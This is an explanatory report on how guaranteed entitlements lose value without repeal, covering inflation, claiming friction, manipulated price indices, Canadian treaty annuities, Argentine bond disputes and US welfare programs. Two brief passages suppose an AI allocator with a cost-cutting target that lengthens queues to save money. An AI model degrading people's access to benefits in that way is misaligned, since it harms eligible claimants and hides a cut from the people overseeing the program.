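# How guaranteed entitlements lose their value without being withdrawn

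## What soft revocation is, and why it is easier than repeal

An entitlement is a right to money, goods or services held by anyone who meets stated conditions. For example, a person who has reached the right age and paid in for long enough gets a public pension, whether or not an official thinks they deserve it. Unemployment benefit, medical treatment, a school place and a monthly budget for a disabled person's care can also be entitlements. The allocator is whoever decides who gets what and delivers it. This is usually a government, sometimes a contractor working for one, and it could be an AI system.

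Soft revocation is a fall in what an entitlement is worth to its holders while its text stays in force and people continue to qualify under it. Openly repealing an entitlement or voting to lower the amount leaves traces that soft revocation does not: a bill, a date, a list of the people who voted for it, and a smaller payment the month after.

A guaranteed entitlement can lose value in five ways without being withdrawn. Prices can rise while the amount stays the same, as happened to annuities that old treaties fixed in dollars. Claiming can get harder, so that fewer eligible people collect. The money or service can come later than it used to. The service can get worse. Finally, everyone else's income can grow while the entitlement does not, so that its holders fall behind in relative but not absolute terms. Indexation, which adjusts an amount automatically in line with a published measure,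 protects against rising prices and, if the measure is average income, against falling behind as well. It does not protect against harder claiming, delays or worse service. Some proposals for life after full automation would have most people living on a single guarantee of this sort, so the problem is not limited to existing pensions and benefits.

### How much is left

To compare the channels one needs a common unit. The accounting is a product of four terms:

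> worth = (amount ÷ price level) × chance of receipt × delay factor × quality factor

The price level is 1 in the starting year. The chance of receipt is the share of eligible people who get the entitlement, which researchers call take-up. The delay factor is the value of a late payment relative to a prompt one, about 0.97 for somebody who discounts the future at 6 percent a year and waits six months. The quality factor works the same way for services. If users would be just as well off with 95 percent of the old care as with all of the present care, the factor is 0.95. If the price index already corrects for falling quality, using the quality factor as well would count the same deterioration twice.

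Relative worth puts the result next to what other people have:

> relative worth = worth ÷ average income

Both figures have to be in the same year's prices. People disagree about whether falling behind others is a loss, so it is better to report relative worth separately from worth.

A hypothetical care budget pays 1,000 a month, and at first every eligible person receives it on time. Over the next ten years, prices rise 3 percent a year while the budget stays at 1,000. By the end, one in ten eligible people no longer gets through the claims process, payments take longer, and the care is somewhat worse.

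| Step | Factor | Worth per month, in starting prices |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ten years of 3% inflation, no indexation | 1 ÷ 1.344 = 0.744 | 744 |
| 90% of eligible people receive it | 0.90 | 670 |
| Payments come later | 0.97 | 650 |
| Care of lower quality | 0.95 | 617 |

The budget is still 1,000 a month on paper but is worth about 617. If real average income grew by 2 percent a year over the same decade, it is now 1.219 times as high. Relative to average income, the budget is then worth 0.617 ÷ 1.219, or about 51 percent of what it was. If it began as a quarter of an average income of 4,000, it ends at a little under 13 percent of average income.

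Inflation causes most of the loss. Alone, it would have taken 256 of the 1,000, while the other three factors together would have taken 171 without it. These add up to more than the 383 that holders actually lost, because each factor reduces only what the others have left. The remaining 617 is an average across nine people in ten who have about 686 each and one who has nothing.

A loss of 383 over ten years comes to 4.7 percent a year, and no single year's loss looks catastrophic. A legislature that wanted the same result at once would have to vote to cut disabled people's care by 38 percent.

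### Why an allocator would erode rather than repeal

*The New Politics of the Welfare State* (Pierson 1996) gives the standard account of why governments so rarely cast that vote. Cutting benefits is politically different from extending them. When a government cuts a pension, pensioners lose a definite sum, often at once, while each taxpayer can expect only a small and uncertain gain later. Pensioners also have organizations that inform and mobilize them. By the late 1980s, the American Association of Retired Persons had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300, more than a hundred of whom worked on legislation. People also react more strongly to losses than to gains. Pierson cites laboratory experiments and American election studies for this "negativity bias", which makes people who lose from a cut more likely than those who gain to remember it when they vote.

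Pierson took the idea of blame avoidance from the political scientist R. Kent Weaver, who argued in 1986 that politicians worry more about escaping blame than about earning credit because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Weaver's blame-avoiding politician keeps awkward questions off the agenda, shifts responsibility to others and finds scapegoats. Pierson applied this to cuts, arguing that a government that wants to spend less will try to make the effects hard to detect or hard to trace to anyone in particular. Wherever it can, it will also seek a broad consensus, so that others share the blame. All the channels of soft revocation make cuts hard to detect and trace. A frozen sum, for example, loses a few percent of its value a year, and inflation appears to be to blame.

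Blame avoidance can also protect an entitlement. Weaver observed that politicians sometimes give up discretion altogether, even where using it would win them credit. With automatic indexation, for example, they get no credit for the yearly increase but don't have to refuse it.

The political danger of open cuts is less certain than Pierson supposed. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, points to newer findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare entitlements. These findings may understate the danger, because governments choose which cuts to make and how to present them. If they mostly make the cuts they expect to get away with, election results will show little punishment whether or not voters would punish the others. Politicians' fear of punishment matters even if it is exaggerated, because they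 choose between a bill and a quiet freeze based on the risk they perceive.

Pierson concluded that, because cuts are so unpopular, the welfare state had proved far more durable than existing theories predicted. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, agreed that American social programs had mostly kept their rules. But he argued that they protected people from less and less, and that scholars who looked only for changes in the rules could not see this. He called the process policy drift, meaning that a policy's effects change because circumstances change while the policy stays the same.

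In Hacker's theory, drift happens when it is hard both to pass new law and to change the existing policy from inside, so the policy stays the same while circumstances change. Passing new law is very hard in the United States, where the president, two chambers and often two parties all have to agree. How hard it is to change a policy from inside depends on how much discretion its administrators have and how strong its supporters are. Where the law is hard to change but administrators have wide discretion, they put the old policy to new uses, which Hacker, following Kathleen Thelen, calls conversion. Where new laws can pass but the old policy has strong defenders, its opponents add a rival scheme next to it ("layering"). Open revision happens only where both kinds of change are easy.

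Soft revocation includes more than drift. Inflation and other people's rising incomes erode a guarantee even when those in charge do nothing, so these two channels are drift in the strict sense. Forms that are harder to complete, longer queues and worse service are closer to conversion, because they usually require someone involved in delivering the entitlement to change what they do.

Hacker illustrates drift with a clause in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which regulates workplace benefits. Until then, the American states regulated private health insurance, and insurers pooled the medical risks of many firms. The clause, which almost nobody noticed at the time, exempted from state regulation any health plan that an employer financed directly. By paying their own workers' claims, large employers escaped the states' rules and stopped sharing the costs of sicker people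 elsewhere. The exemption later hindered states that tried to extend coverage to the growing number of uninsured people. Employers needed no new legislation to keep it, only for Congress not to amend the law, and they got that fairly easily.

By his figures, the share of American workers with health insurance from their own employer fell from 66 to 54 percent between 1979 and 1998. Among the lowest-paid fifth, it fell from almost 42 percent to just over 26. Congress left the regulation of private health plans much as it was during those years. When President Clinton proposed a national plan in the early 1990s to make up for the decline, employers, insurers and conservatives defeated it. A study of policy change that counts only laws passed would record nothing for this episode.

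These figures are good evidence that protection can fall while the rules stay the same, but weaker evidence that entitlements lose value, because no law obliged employers to offer health insurance. Hacker's more direct evidence includes Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, whose beneficiaries were spending a larger share of their income on medical care than when the program began. He also cites work by Suzanne Mettler and Andrew Milstein showing that unemployment benefits, food stamps and cash aid to poor families lost value after inflation. He gives the Medicare point and this work one sentence each. Congress did expand Medicaid, the insurance program for the poor, in the 1980s and added a program for children in 1997, but Hacker judges that this made up for only part of the private decline. He calls his own survey of the wider field "impressionistic".

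It is harder to say how much the politics mattered. Medical costs rose much faster than median wages, and some employers would have dropped their plans with or without a lobby in Washington. Hacker does not try to estimate the effect of blocking legislation, which would require knowing what Congress would otherwise have passed and how well it would have worked. He does offer some direct evidence of strategy, quoting Newt Gingrich, then the Republican Speaker of the House, who predicted in 1995 that traditional Medicare would "wither on the vine" and explained that getting rid of it at once would not be politically smart. Erosion may also make repeal easier. In *Layering and Drift*, Farrell (2005) infers from Hacker's argument that a program that fits people's needs worse every year has fewer people willing to defend it.

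Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, add a reason why voters seldom stop the process. People can object to a cut by comparing this month's payment with last month's, but to object to drift they have to argue that an update that never happened would have produced a result nobody has seen. Campaigners can make that argument, but it is complicated and opponents can always contest it, so the fight is mostly between organized groups, out of public view.

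Galvin and Hacker also found that the losers eventually respond. Groups that had backed the policy look for ways around it, and new groups form among the people it now serves badly. Of the four American cases they followed (labor law, health care, welfare and disability insurance), health care and welfare ended in major legislation. In welfare and disability insurance the drift had gone upward, with the programs expanding under unchanged rules. Drift can therefore go in either direction, and soft revocation refers only to the downward kind.

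Economists call it money illusion when people judge a sum by its face value (its nominal value) rather than by what it will buy (its real value). In 1986 Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked people whether various pay changes were fair. When an employer cut wages by 7 percent and there was no inflation, 62 percent of respondents judged it unfair. When the employer raised wages by 5 percent and inflation was 12 percent, only 22 percent did, although workers lost about 6 percent of their purchasing power. An allocator who wants to save 6 percent could likewise either cut the nominal amount or raise it by less than inflation.

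In *Money Illusion*, Shafir, Diamond and Tversky (1997) explained such answers by saying that people think in both nominal and real terms but give more weight to the nominal. In one of their questions, Adam inherits 200,000 dollars and buys a house with it. Over the next year all prices fall by about 25 percent, and he sells the house for 154,000. He has lost 46,000 dollars in nominal terms, but the sale money buys almost 3 percent more than his inheritance did a year earlier.

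Researchers disagree about whether this is an illusion. In *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, Petersen and Winn (2014) ran a price-setting experiment based on an earlier design by Fehr and Tyran. They found no evidence that participants chose a high nominal payoff over a high real one. Participants did use nominal payoffs as a shortcut for choosing among options that were equally good in real terms. Petersen and Winn concluded that prices adjusted slowly mostly because the task was difficult, and that money illusion had at most a secondary effect.

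Under soft revocation, a care recipient whose letter shows 1,000 every year will protest less than one whose letter shows a falling number, whether the reason is a bias or the nuisance of looking up ten years of inflation. If the trouble is mostly the arithmetic, printing the budget's value in starting-year prices on the same letter should restore a good part of the protest, whereas a stubborn bias would persist despite the extra line. Neither experiment involved people who depend on a benefit, so this is a guess about them.

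Politicians can choose between eroding an entitlement and repealing it, but a benefits office or private contractor has no authority to repeal anything. It controls the forms, the queue, the number of staff and their training, so if it has to save money, it can only save it there. Michael Lipsky was writing about this kind of "bureaucratic disentitlement" as early as 1984. An AI system that a government put in charge of delivering care budgets, with a target for lower spending, would be in the same position as the contractor.

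### Does neglect count?

Three hypothetical countries have the same care budget of 1,000, the same 3 percent inflation and no indexation. In the first, nobody in government thinks about the budget for ten years. In the second, officials see a table each spring showing the budget's falling value and leave the amount unchanged. In the third, a member of parliament introduces a bill to index the budget, but opponents who want the budget to disappear keep the bill from coming to a vote. After ten years, holders in all three countries have a budget worth 744 in original prices. Do all three cases count as soft revocation?

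Scholars of drift disagree about whether it must be deliberate, and some have changed their position. Hacker wrote in 2004 that drift may be wholly inadvertent, but he insisted that much of it came from people deliberately keeping programs from adapting. In a 2019 working paper, Galvin and Hacker defined drift more narrowly, as deliberately holding a policy in place while its context shifts. Only the third country clearly fits that definition, though the second may. The version published in 2020 dropped the requirement that drift be deliberate. Under its definition, drift can occur without active blocking, when lawmakers lack the votes for an update or have simply put other things first.

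There are good reasons to require some kind of intent. Revocation is something people do, and without a requirement of intent, inflation would make almost any fixed sum count as soft revocation, including sums that a legislature meant to fade, such as a transitional payment. An allocator also cannot be held responsible for every change that affects an entitlement's value. Medicare's administrators, for example, did not choose the rise in medical costs.

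However, intent is hard to prove, and blame avoidance consists largely of making it harder. A definition that depends on motive would leave out the most skillful cases. It would also be less useful to the holders, who need to know what they have lost before they can ask why. And if the allocator is an AI system that has lengthened a queue because longer queues lowered its costs, it may be unclear what would count as a motive. This report therefore defines soft revocation by its effect, so all three countries count.

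Intent is then a separate question, with three grades: neglect, a knowing failure to update, and active blocking. The grade matters in practice because a legislature that merely forgot will probably agree to indexation once somebody points out the loss, whereas people who are blocking an update will block the indexation bill too. How soon neglect becomes a knowing failure depends on the channel. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so a government can hardly claim for long that it didn't know how much value a frozen sum was losing, but few governments have comparable regular data on the quality of home care.

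### Telling it apart from an open decision

Democracies have the right to cut entitlements, so a definition of soft revocation that treated every cut as a breach would be useless. A loss is soft revocation, rather than an open change, when nobody decided on it where the holders could see.

An entitlement has been softly revoked if it became worth less to the people who meet its conditions between two named years, and nobody with authority to change it had made a public decision beforehand that stated who would lose and roughly how much. If there was such a decision, the change is open, however harsh.

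By this test, the vote to cut the care budget to 617 is open. A vote to freeze the budget for ten years is also open if the government published an estimate of how much inflation would reduce its value, even though the entire loss comes from inflation. A freeze that happens because nobody proposes an increase is soft. A new rule that care recipients must renew their claim every six months is also soft if the notice described the form but not how many people would drop off the list, because the officials publicly decided only on the paperwork.

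Failed updates are hard to classify. If a parliament debates a bill to index the budget, knowing the projected loss, and votes it down, a majority has chosen the loss and can answer for it at the next election. If the same bill dies in a committee that never meets on it, nobody has chosen the loss. This distinction departs from Hacker's argument, which would treat both cases as politically driven drift, but it is one that voters could use.

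A stated estimate also makes it possible to separate the loss the government openly chose from the loss due to soft revocation. Suppose the government openly freezes the budget and expects 2 percent inflation, which would reduce the real value of the 1,000 by about 180 over ten years. If inflation turns out to be 3 percent, the loss is 256. The government openly chose the first 180, and the other 76 is soft revocation, which grows every year that the government sees the new inflation figures and doesn't revise its estimate.

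## Amounts that are not adjusted for prices

Anybody can work out in advance how fast a fixed payment loses value. If an allocator pays an amount A and prices rise at a steady rate π each year, the payment after t years is worth, in starting prices,

> worth = A ÷ (1 + π)^t

If inflation is uneven, A divided by the ratio of the later price level to the starting one gives the answer. The half-life, meaning the time a payment takes to lose half its value, is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + π). It doesn't depend on the size of the payment, so a large pension and a small one decay equally fast. For a payment of 1,000 a year:

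| Inflation | Half-life | Worth after 10 years | Worth after 50 years | All future payments added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 years | 820 | 372 | 50,000 |
| 3% | 23.4 years | 744 | 228 | 33,333 |
| 7% | 10.2 years | 508 | 34 | 14,286 |

The last column is the total, in starting prices, of every payment the holder and the holder's heirs will ever get, which equals A ÷ π. At 3 percent inflation, 1,000 a year forever buys as much as an indexed 1,000 a year for 33 years.

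Many central banks aim for 2 percent inflation, so a fixed pension loses half its value in 35 years even when the central bank hits its target. Increases smaller than inflation slow this loss but do not stop it. If the allocator raises a payment of A by a rate u each year and inflation is π, the payment is worth A × ((1 + u) ÷ (1 + π))^t after t years. With 3 percent inflation and 2 percent increases, it loses half its value in 71 years.

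A temporary freeze permanently reduces what a payment can buy unless later increases make up for the missed ones. After three years without an increase at 3 percent inflation, a payment buys 8.5 percent less, and that loss remains after full indexation resumes.

### The Canadian treaty annuities

From 1850 until the early twentieth century, many First Nations in what is now Canada signed treaties ceding land to the Crown (the Canadian state and the colonial governments before it). In return, the Crown agreed, among other things, to make a small payment every year forever. It still makes these payments, which are $4 or $5 a person depending on the treaty, according to Jack Farrell (2026) in *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity*.

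The Prince Albert Daily Herald's *LLRIB says it will pursue ‘all legal action and political avenues necessary’* (2026) puts the present value of a $5 payment from 1914 at $139.50. Prices therefore rose about 28-fold in 112 years, an average of 3.0 percent a year. The purchasing power of $5 has halved nearly five times, so $5 now buys what 18 cents bought in 1914.

In the Robinson treaties of 1850, the Crown agreed to raise the annuity if the land produced enough revenue, but in later treaties it agreed only to pay a fixed sum.

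### An annuity with a clause for increases

The Robinson treaties cover more than 100,000 square kilometers of Anishinaabe territory north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior. The colonial government was in financial crisis and thought the land was poor. Other treaties of the time paid about $10 a person, and Shingwaukonse, a Lake Huron chief, asked for that amount more than once. William Benjamin Robinson, the government's negotiator, refused. He had enough money for about $1.70 a person in the Lake Huron communities and $1.60 in the Lake Superior ones.

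The Anishinaabe accepted a low starting annuity, but an augmentation clause made up part of the difference. The government would increase the annuity if the territory ever produced enough to let it do so "without incurring loss". The Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024) that no earlier treaty had tied an annuity to the future value of the land.

A proviso in the clause limited the payment to each individual to one pound, then about $4, "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order". Another proviso reduced the annuity in proportion if the number of Anishinaabe fell below two-thirds of the number in 1850. The reduction followed a formula, whereas an increase above $4 required a decision by the Crown.

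Chiefs demanded an increase for years, and in 1875 Canada raised the annuity to $4. They also won arrears for the years since 1850, but Canada, Ontario and Quebec fought in court over which of them owed the money, and payment began only in 1903. The annuity never rose again. Someone born into one of these communities in 1875 who lived to seventy would have collected about $280, while governments and mining companies drew wealth from the land.

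The Superior First Nations sued in 2001 and the Huron in 2014. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, neither Canada nor Ontario denied having broken the promise. They still disagreed with the First Nations about what the Crown had promised.

- The trial judge, Patricia Hennessy, held that the Crown had to increase the annuity whenever its net revenue from the land allowed, and that the First Nations were owed a "fair share" of that revenue. She read the $4 limit as applying only to the part handed to individuals, so that the annuity owed to the community as a whole had no ceiling.
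- Most of the appeal judges accepted her reading except for the fair share, which they could not find in the treaties.
- Ontario had maintained until recently that the Crown could do as it pleased above $4.

Ontario also asked the trial judge to read an implied inflation adjustment into the treaties, even though this would raise its payments. It probably did so because indexing would cost less than the First Nations' claim. By the Herald's comparison, $4 indexed since 1914 would be about $112 a person today, whereas the Superior First Nations were seeking a share of more than a century of resource revenue. Hennessy refused because the parties had written the augmentation clause to deal with such changes.

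### Discretion that a court can review

In July 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both Hennessy's reading and the idea of free choice. It found that there was a single annuity, with no separate uncapped part for the community. Nobody had negotiated a split annuity, a government in financial trouble was unlikely to have agreed to unlimited increases, and for more than 170 years the payments had almost always gone to individuals. The judges called the $4 a "soft cap". The Crown had to increase the annuity up to $4 when revenue allowed, and had discretion over any further increase.

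In exercising its discretion, the Crown must consider "from time to time" whether it can pay more without loss. If it can, it must decide whether to pay more and how much more. A court can review that decision and how often the Crown considers an increase.

These duties rest on the honor of the Crown, a constitutional principle that officials acting for the state must deal honorably with Indigenous peoples. It requires the Crown to carry out treaty promises diligently and with their purpose in mind. The Court held that the duty could not be merely procedural. If the Crown only had to consider an increase, a minister could comply by reviewing the payment every year and leaving it at $4. The Court also held that the Crown could not reasonably have thought $4 a year honorable. By never considering an increase after 1875, the Crown had breached the treaties and left the Anishinaabe with an "empty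 shell of a treaty promise".

The First Nations had also asked the Court to impose a fiduciary duty, which would have obliged the Crown to act in their best interests. The Court declined because the Crown has to weigh their claim against the needs of everybody else. For the same reason, the Court did not calculate the compensation itself. The Crown had promised to consider increases and decide on them, and a sum set by a court would have taken that decision away. The Court gave the Crown and the Superior First Nations six months to negotiate. If they could not agree, the Crown had to name an amount and explain it, and a court could then send the amount back or replace it.

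The weakness of this remedy is that the Crown, which neglected its promise for almost 150 years, makes the first estimate of what it owes. The Court said it sympathized with this objection and ruled out any further delay requested by the Crown. But it told reviewing judges to show the Crown some deference, because more than one amount could be honorable.

### What the clause was worth in the end

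The Huron First Nations had already settled in 2023, when Canada and Ontario agreed to pay 21 communities $10 billion for past breaches. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice approved the agreement in *Mike Restoule v. The Attorney General of Canada* (2024). The lawyers were to receive five percent, or $510 million. Castanet's *Judge says $510M in fees for lawyers in treaty case was unreasonable* reports that two of the First Nations objected and a judge cut the fee to $23 million. He noted that fifteen of the communities had received less than the lawyers.

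The Superior First Nations had claimed about $126 billion, roughly two-thirds of Ontario's annual revenue. Their lawyer, Harley Schachter, told the National Observer (2024) that Canada had proposed "a couple billion". The six months for negotiation ended in January 2025 without a deal, and the two governments set the amount themselves (SNNewsWatch, *No deal*, 2025).

They chose $3.6 billion, about 3 percent of the claim. CP24 (2026), reporting on the court's review, attributed the gap between this amount and the Huron settlement to the smaller population, a difference in incomes and the lower value of the minerals taken from the area. Hennessy heard the First Nations' objections in June 2025. On February 27, 2026, she found the amount reasonable and left it in place, as the Pic Mobert First Nation explained to its members.

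The plaintiffs set the claim themselves, so the fact that $3.6 billion was 3 percent of it doesn't prove the amount was too low. But the gap shows how widely outcomes can vary under a discretionary clause. Without a formula, the parties had to argue over what share was honorable as well as over the accounts, and the payer's answer stood because it was defensible.

The money covers only the past. The National Observer noted that both groups can expect larger annuities in future, but the payment was still $4 when CP24 reported on the ruling in March 2026. The Crown now has to reconsider the amount from time to time, and if it delays again, the First Nations can go back to court and rely on the declaration they already have.

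### Annuities without one

Canada handled claims under the later treaties very differently. In February 2025, the Lac La Ronge Indian Band in Saskatchewan, which joined Treaty 6 in 1889, asked the federal government to negotiate over its $5 annuity, unchanged since 1876, arguing that Canada should have maintained the payment's purchasing power. Canada refused on March 24, 2026. In an email to the Northern Advocate, quoted in the Herald, a government spokesperson wrote that Treaty 6 "does not set out increases to annuity payments" and that Canada had made the payments as required.

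An annuity can be paid in full and still lose more than 95 percent of its value. Under the legal principle of nominalism, a debtor discharges a debt by paying the stated number of dollars, whatever they now buy. The holder of an unindexed entitlement therefore cannot claim a breach, because the allocator pays the amount stated in the text.

| Treaty | Yearly payment per person | Clause for increases | State of the claim |
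|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson-Huron, 1850 | About $1.70, then $4 from 1875 | Yes | $10 billion settlement, 2023 |
| Robinson-Superior, 1850 | About $1.60, then $4 from 1875 | Yes | $3.6 billion, which a judge found reasonable in February 2026 |
| Treaty 1, 1871 | $3, then $5 from 1875 | No | In court in February 2026, $11 billion sought |
| Treaty 5, 1875 | $5 | No | Lawsuit since 2023 |
| Treaty 6, 1876 | $5 | No | Canada refused to negotiate, March 2026 |
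| Treaty 8, 1899 | $5 | No | Lawsuit since July 2026 |

The Treaty 1 First Nations were in court in Winnipeg in February 2026, asking for an inflation adjustment and $11 billion in compensation. When Canada refused the Lac La Ronge claim a month later, its spokesperson said the legal question was still before the courts and the Specific Claims Tribunal, which decides such grievances. The Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation in Alberta sued in July over the $5 it has received under Treaty 8 since 1899. Farrell reports that the First Nation wants no damages for the past 127 years, only a payment that is of real help from now on. Indexing from 1914 would cost the government only about $135 a year more for each member, so the large sums come from the missed years.

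Both sides can draw on *Restoule*. The Supreme Court described the Robinson treaties as a departure from the fixed annuities in other treaties. This supports Canada's position, because if the Crown knew how to write a clause for increases and left it out of the others, it probably meant those annuities to stay fixed. But the Court also repeated that judges should not read old treaties in a strict technical sense, that they should resolve ambiguities in favor of the Indigenous signatories, and that treaty rights are not frozen at the date of signing. Hennessy refused to imply an inflation adjustment because another clause already served that purpose, and this reason doesn't apply to a treaty without such a clause.

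Chief Allan Adam of the Athabasca Chipewyan says his ancestors signed expecting the benefits to continue for generations without losing value. Prices in much of the world fell between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, so officials and chiefs of that period had little reason to think about lasting inflation. The parties are therefore unlikely to have silently agreed to index the annuity, but the First Nations are also unlikely to have knowingly accepted the risk of inflation. The courts will have to decide which of these points matters more. Canada raised the Treaty 1 annuity from $3 to $5 four years after signing, which shows that it could choose to increase a fixed sum, but not that it owed any later increase.

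Lac La Ronge's chief, Tammy Cook-Searson, says that Canada recently settled annuity claims with Treaty 8 First Nations while refusing hers. If so, Canada isn't relying only on the treaty text to decide which First Nations get an offer.

### Limits and grants in the United States

A benefit whose payments rise with prices can still lose value if one of its conditions is a fixed sum. Supplemental Security Income, the American program that pays cash to poor people who are old, blind or disabled, raises its payments with consumer prices every year. But a single recipient may not have more than $2,000 in countable savings, and a couple no more than $3,000. Congress set those limits for 1989 and has not changed them. Prices have risen about 2.6-fold since, so the limit for a single person would now be above $5,000 if it had kept pace. A recipient whose savings go even slightly over the limit loses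 the whole payment until they fall back within it.

The formula in the previous section would leave out this loss because it counts only eligible people, and somebody with $2,500 in the bank is no longer eligible. The payment keeps its value and take-up may not change, but the entitlement reaches fewer of the people Congress meant it for. Measuring the loss requires counting everyone who would have qualified if the limit had risen with prices.

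Until 1996, the federal government matched part of what each state spent on cash aid to poor families, so federal spending rose when more families needed help. Congress then replaced this with a block grant, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, of about $16.5 billion a year for all states together, with no adjustment for inflation. States must also spend a share of what they spent in 1994 from their own budgets, and that amount is not adjusted for inflation either.

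In 1996 Congress voted openly to end families' entitlement to cash aid, and the law says that no individual is entitled to help under the new program. The program's grant is not adjusted for prices, which doubled in the United States between 1996 and 2024, with inflation averaging about 2.5 percent a year. The grant therefore lost half its value without Congress having to vote on it.

### When the payer controls the index

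Once a payment is indexed, its real value depends on how price rises are measured. If the body that allocates the payment also produces the index, it can keep the promise and the yearly increase in place but still reduce what the payment buys by understating inflation.

In January 2007, Argentina's government replaced the officials in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. For years afterwards, the official inflation rate was far below private and provincial estimates. In 2011, the government fined private economists who published their own figures, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured the country over its inflation and output data. In a 2013 paper, the economist Alberto Cavallo tested the official numbers by collecting prices from supermarket websites in five Latin American countries. His indexes matched official inflation in Brazil,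 Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina his rate was nearly three times the official one. Because the method worked in the other four countries, a flaw in online prices is unlikely to explain the gap.

Argentina's government had a direct financial interest in understating inflation, since it had issued peso bonds whose principal rose with the official price index. If true inflation is 20 percent and the official rate is 8 percent, an indexed payment keeps 1.08 ÷ 1.20, or 90 percent, of its value each year. It loses about a third of its value in four years and half in under seven. The recipient is still better off than with no indexation, but the annual increase makes the loss harder to notice.

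Understating inflation can also cost a government money. Statisticians calculate real growth by taking price increases out of the growth in spending, so a price index that is too low tends to make growth look too high. When Argentina restructured its defaulted debt in 2005 and 2010, it issued securities that paid out when the economy did well. Holders received a payment for a given year only if GDP, the country's total output, exceeded a "base case figure", according to A&O Shearman's *Perhaps cry for me* (2024).

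The dispute in London was over how to measure GDP. Statisticians compare output between years by valuing it at the prices of one base year. According to Patton (2023), in *Euro 1.33 billion bond defeat for Republic of Argentina*, Argentina changed its base year from 1993 to 2004 and made no payment for 2013. Changing the base year is routine, and the old one was due for replacement after twenty years, so the change alone doesn't prove bad faith. But the threshold must then also be converted into the new prices.

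Suppose that output in the old prices is 110 and the threshold is 100, so a payment is due. In the new prices, output is 330. If the threshold is multiplied by 3, it becomes 300 and the payment is still due. If a different conversion method multiplies it by 3.4, it becomes 340 and the government owes nothing, even though the economy is the same size. Because the securities paid out only above a threshold, a modest difference in method could eliminate the entire year's payment.

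Argentina and the investors disagreed about what the securities' provision for converting the threshold meant. Four investors with about 48 percent of the securities sued in 2019. In April 2023 the High Court in London ordered Argentina to pay them about €1.33 billion, with interest from December 2014, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina loses US$1.5-billion UK case over GDP-linked bonds*. Argentina had to deposit €330 million with the court before it could appeal, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds EUR 1.3 billion judgment* (2024). It lost the appeal in June 2024, and Reuters (2024) put the bill at €1.56 billion, or $1.67 billion. Argentina's lawyers had argued that paying could threaten the country's ability to service its other debts.

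A written formula can also favor the payer, so holders of a linked payment need to check the buyback terms as carefully as the index. Greece's GDP-linked securities gave it an option to buy them back at a price set by a contractual formula. In May 2026, the English High Court upheld both the purchase and Greece's calculation of the price, according to *Greece Secures Landmark Ruling in €62 Billion GDP-Linked Securities Case* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, which represented Greece.

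The Argentine investors won because they had a contract that specified the conversion, a foreign court to enforce it, and enough money at stake to justify years of litigation. Someone living on an indexed benefit usually has none of these. If the official index rises by 8 percent while shop prices rise by 20 percent, a monthly payment of 1,000 loses about 100 in purchasing power after a year. To recover the loss, the holder would have to prove the national statistics wrong in a dispute with the government that compiles them, so it matters whether someone independent of the payer measures prices.

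## Forms, proofs and renewals that keep eligible people from being paid

An accurate index protects only the people who collect the payment. Others who qualify get nothing, and an allocator can increase their number without changing the amount or the eligibility rules. Doing so lowers the chance of receipt in the accounting formula.

### Where a claim can fail

Suppose a woman loses her job, and her income now qualifies her for help with food and medical bills. To get that help, she has to know the programs exist and believe she qualifies. She has to fill in the application, find the payslips and lease to support it, and appeal if the decision is wrong. Six or twelve months later she has to renew, which repeats some of these steps.

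Small losses at each step multiply. If 90 percent of eligible people know about a program, 90 percent of those think they qualify, and 95 percent get through each of the form, the documents and the decision, then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 69 percent, end up with the benefit. Renewals reduce that share further. If 3 percent of recipients who still qualify fail each renewal and never return, 74 percent of them remain after ten years of yearly renewals, but only 54 percent after ten years of half-yearly ones. Many people do return, often after losing a few months of payments.

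*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) sorts what claimants go through into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out about a program and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and renewals. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and loss of control over one's affairs. Surveys cited in the paper found that 43 percent of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages through the tax system, had not heard of it. Of likely eligible people who did not get food stamps, 27 percent said they would not apply. Many of them did not want to depend on the government, or did not want other shoppers to see them paying with food stamps.

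Moynihan and colleagues also collected estimates of take-up, mostly from the 2000s:

| American program | Share of eligible people who received it |
|---|---|
| Social Security pensions and Medicare | Nearly 100% |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | 75% |
| Food stamps (SNAP) | About 67% |
| Medicaid | 50–70% |
| Supplemental Security Income | 40–60% |
| Unemployment insurance | 30–60% |
| Cash aid to poor families before the 1996 reform | 77–86% |
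| Cash aid to poor families after it | 42–52% |

They attribute the gap between the first row and the programs for the poor to the work of establishing who is eligible, which falls largely on claimants. That can't be the whole explanation, because a lifetime pension is worth more trouble than a few months of food stamps. The last two rows compare programs for much the same families, but the 1996 law also introduced work rules and time limits, so paperwork explains only part of the drop between them.

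### Friction as a way to save money

Michael Lipsky's 1984 article on bureaucratic disentitlement described how public authorities reduce what they owe through obscure routine decisions, or by failing to make decisions. He argued that officials escape the usual accountability of government because this happens out of public view. Gary Blasi, a legal aid lawyer, used the idea in *Litigation Strategies for Addressing Bureaucratic Disentitlement* (1987–88) to explain what he had seen in Los Angeles.

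The county's General Relief program was for destitute people who qualified for nothing else. Nearly ten thousand people applied each month, about two-thirds of them homeless. The county gave homeless applicants hotel vouchers while it considered their claims, and paid successful applicants $312 a month. In 1983 lawyers interviewed people in the waiting rooms and learned that the county was turning away hundreds who had no birth certificate or driver's license. Welfare workers said they applied this rule more or less strictly depending on how many people were asking for help.

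On December 12, 1983, a telephone survey found 206 vacancies in the voucher hotels. On December 20 a judge ordered the county to stop withholding emergency shelter from homeless people while it checked their identity. A second survey, in the first week of January, found fewer than twelve vacancies. The following year, a senior county welfare official told a coalition of homelessness groups that the application process "was designed to be rough" and to exclude people.

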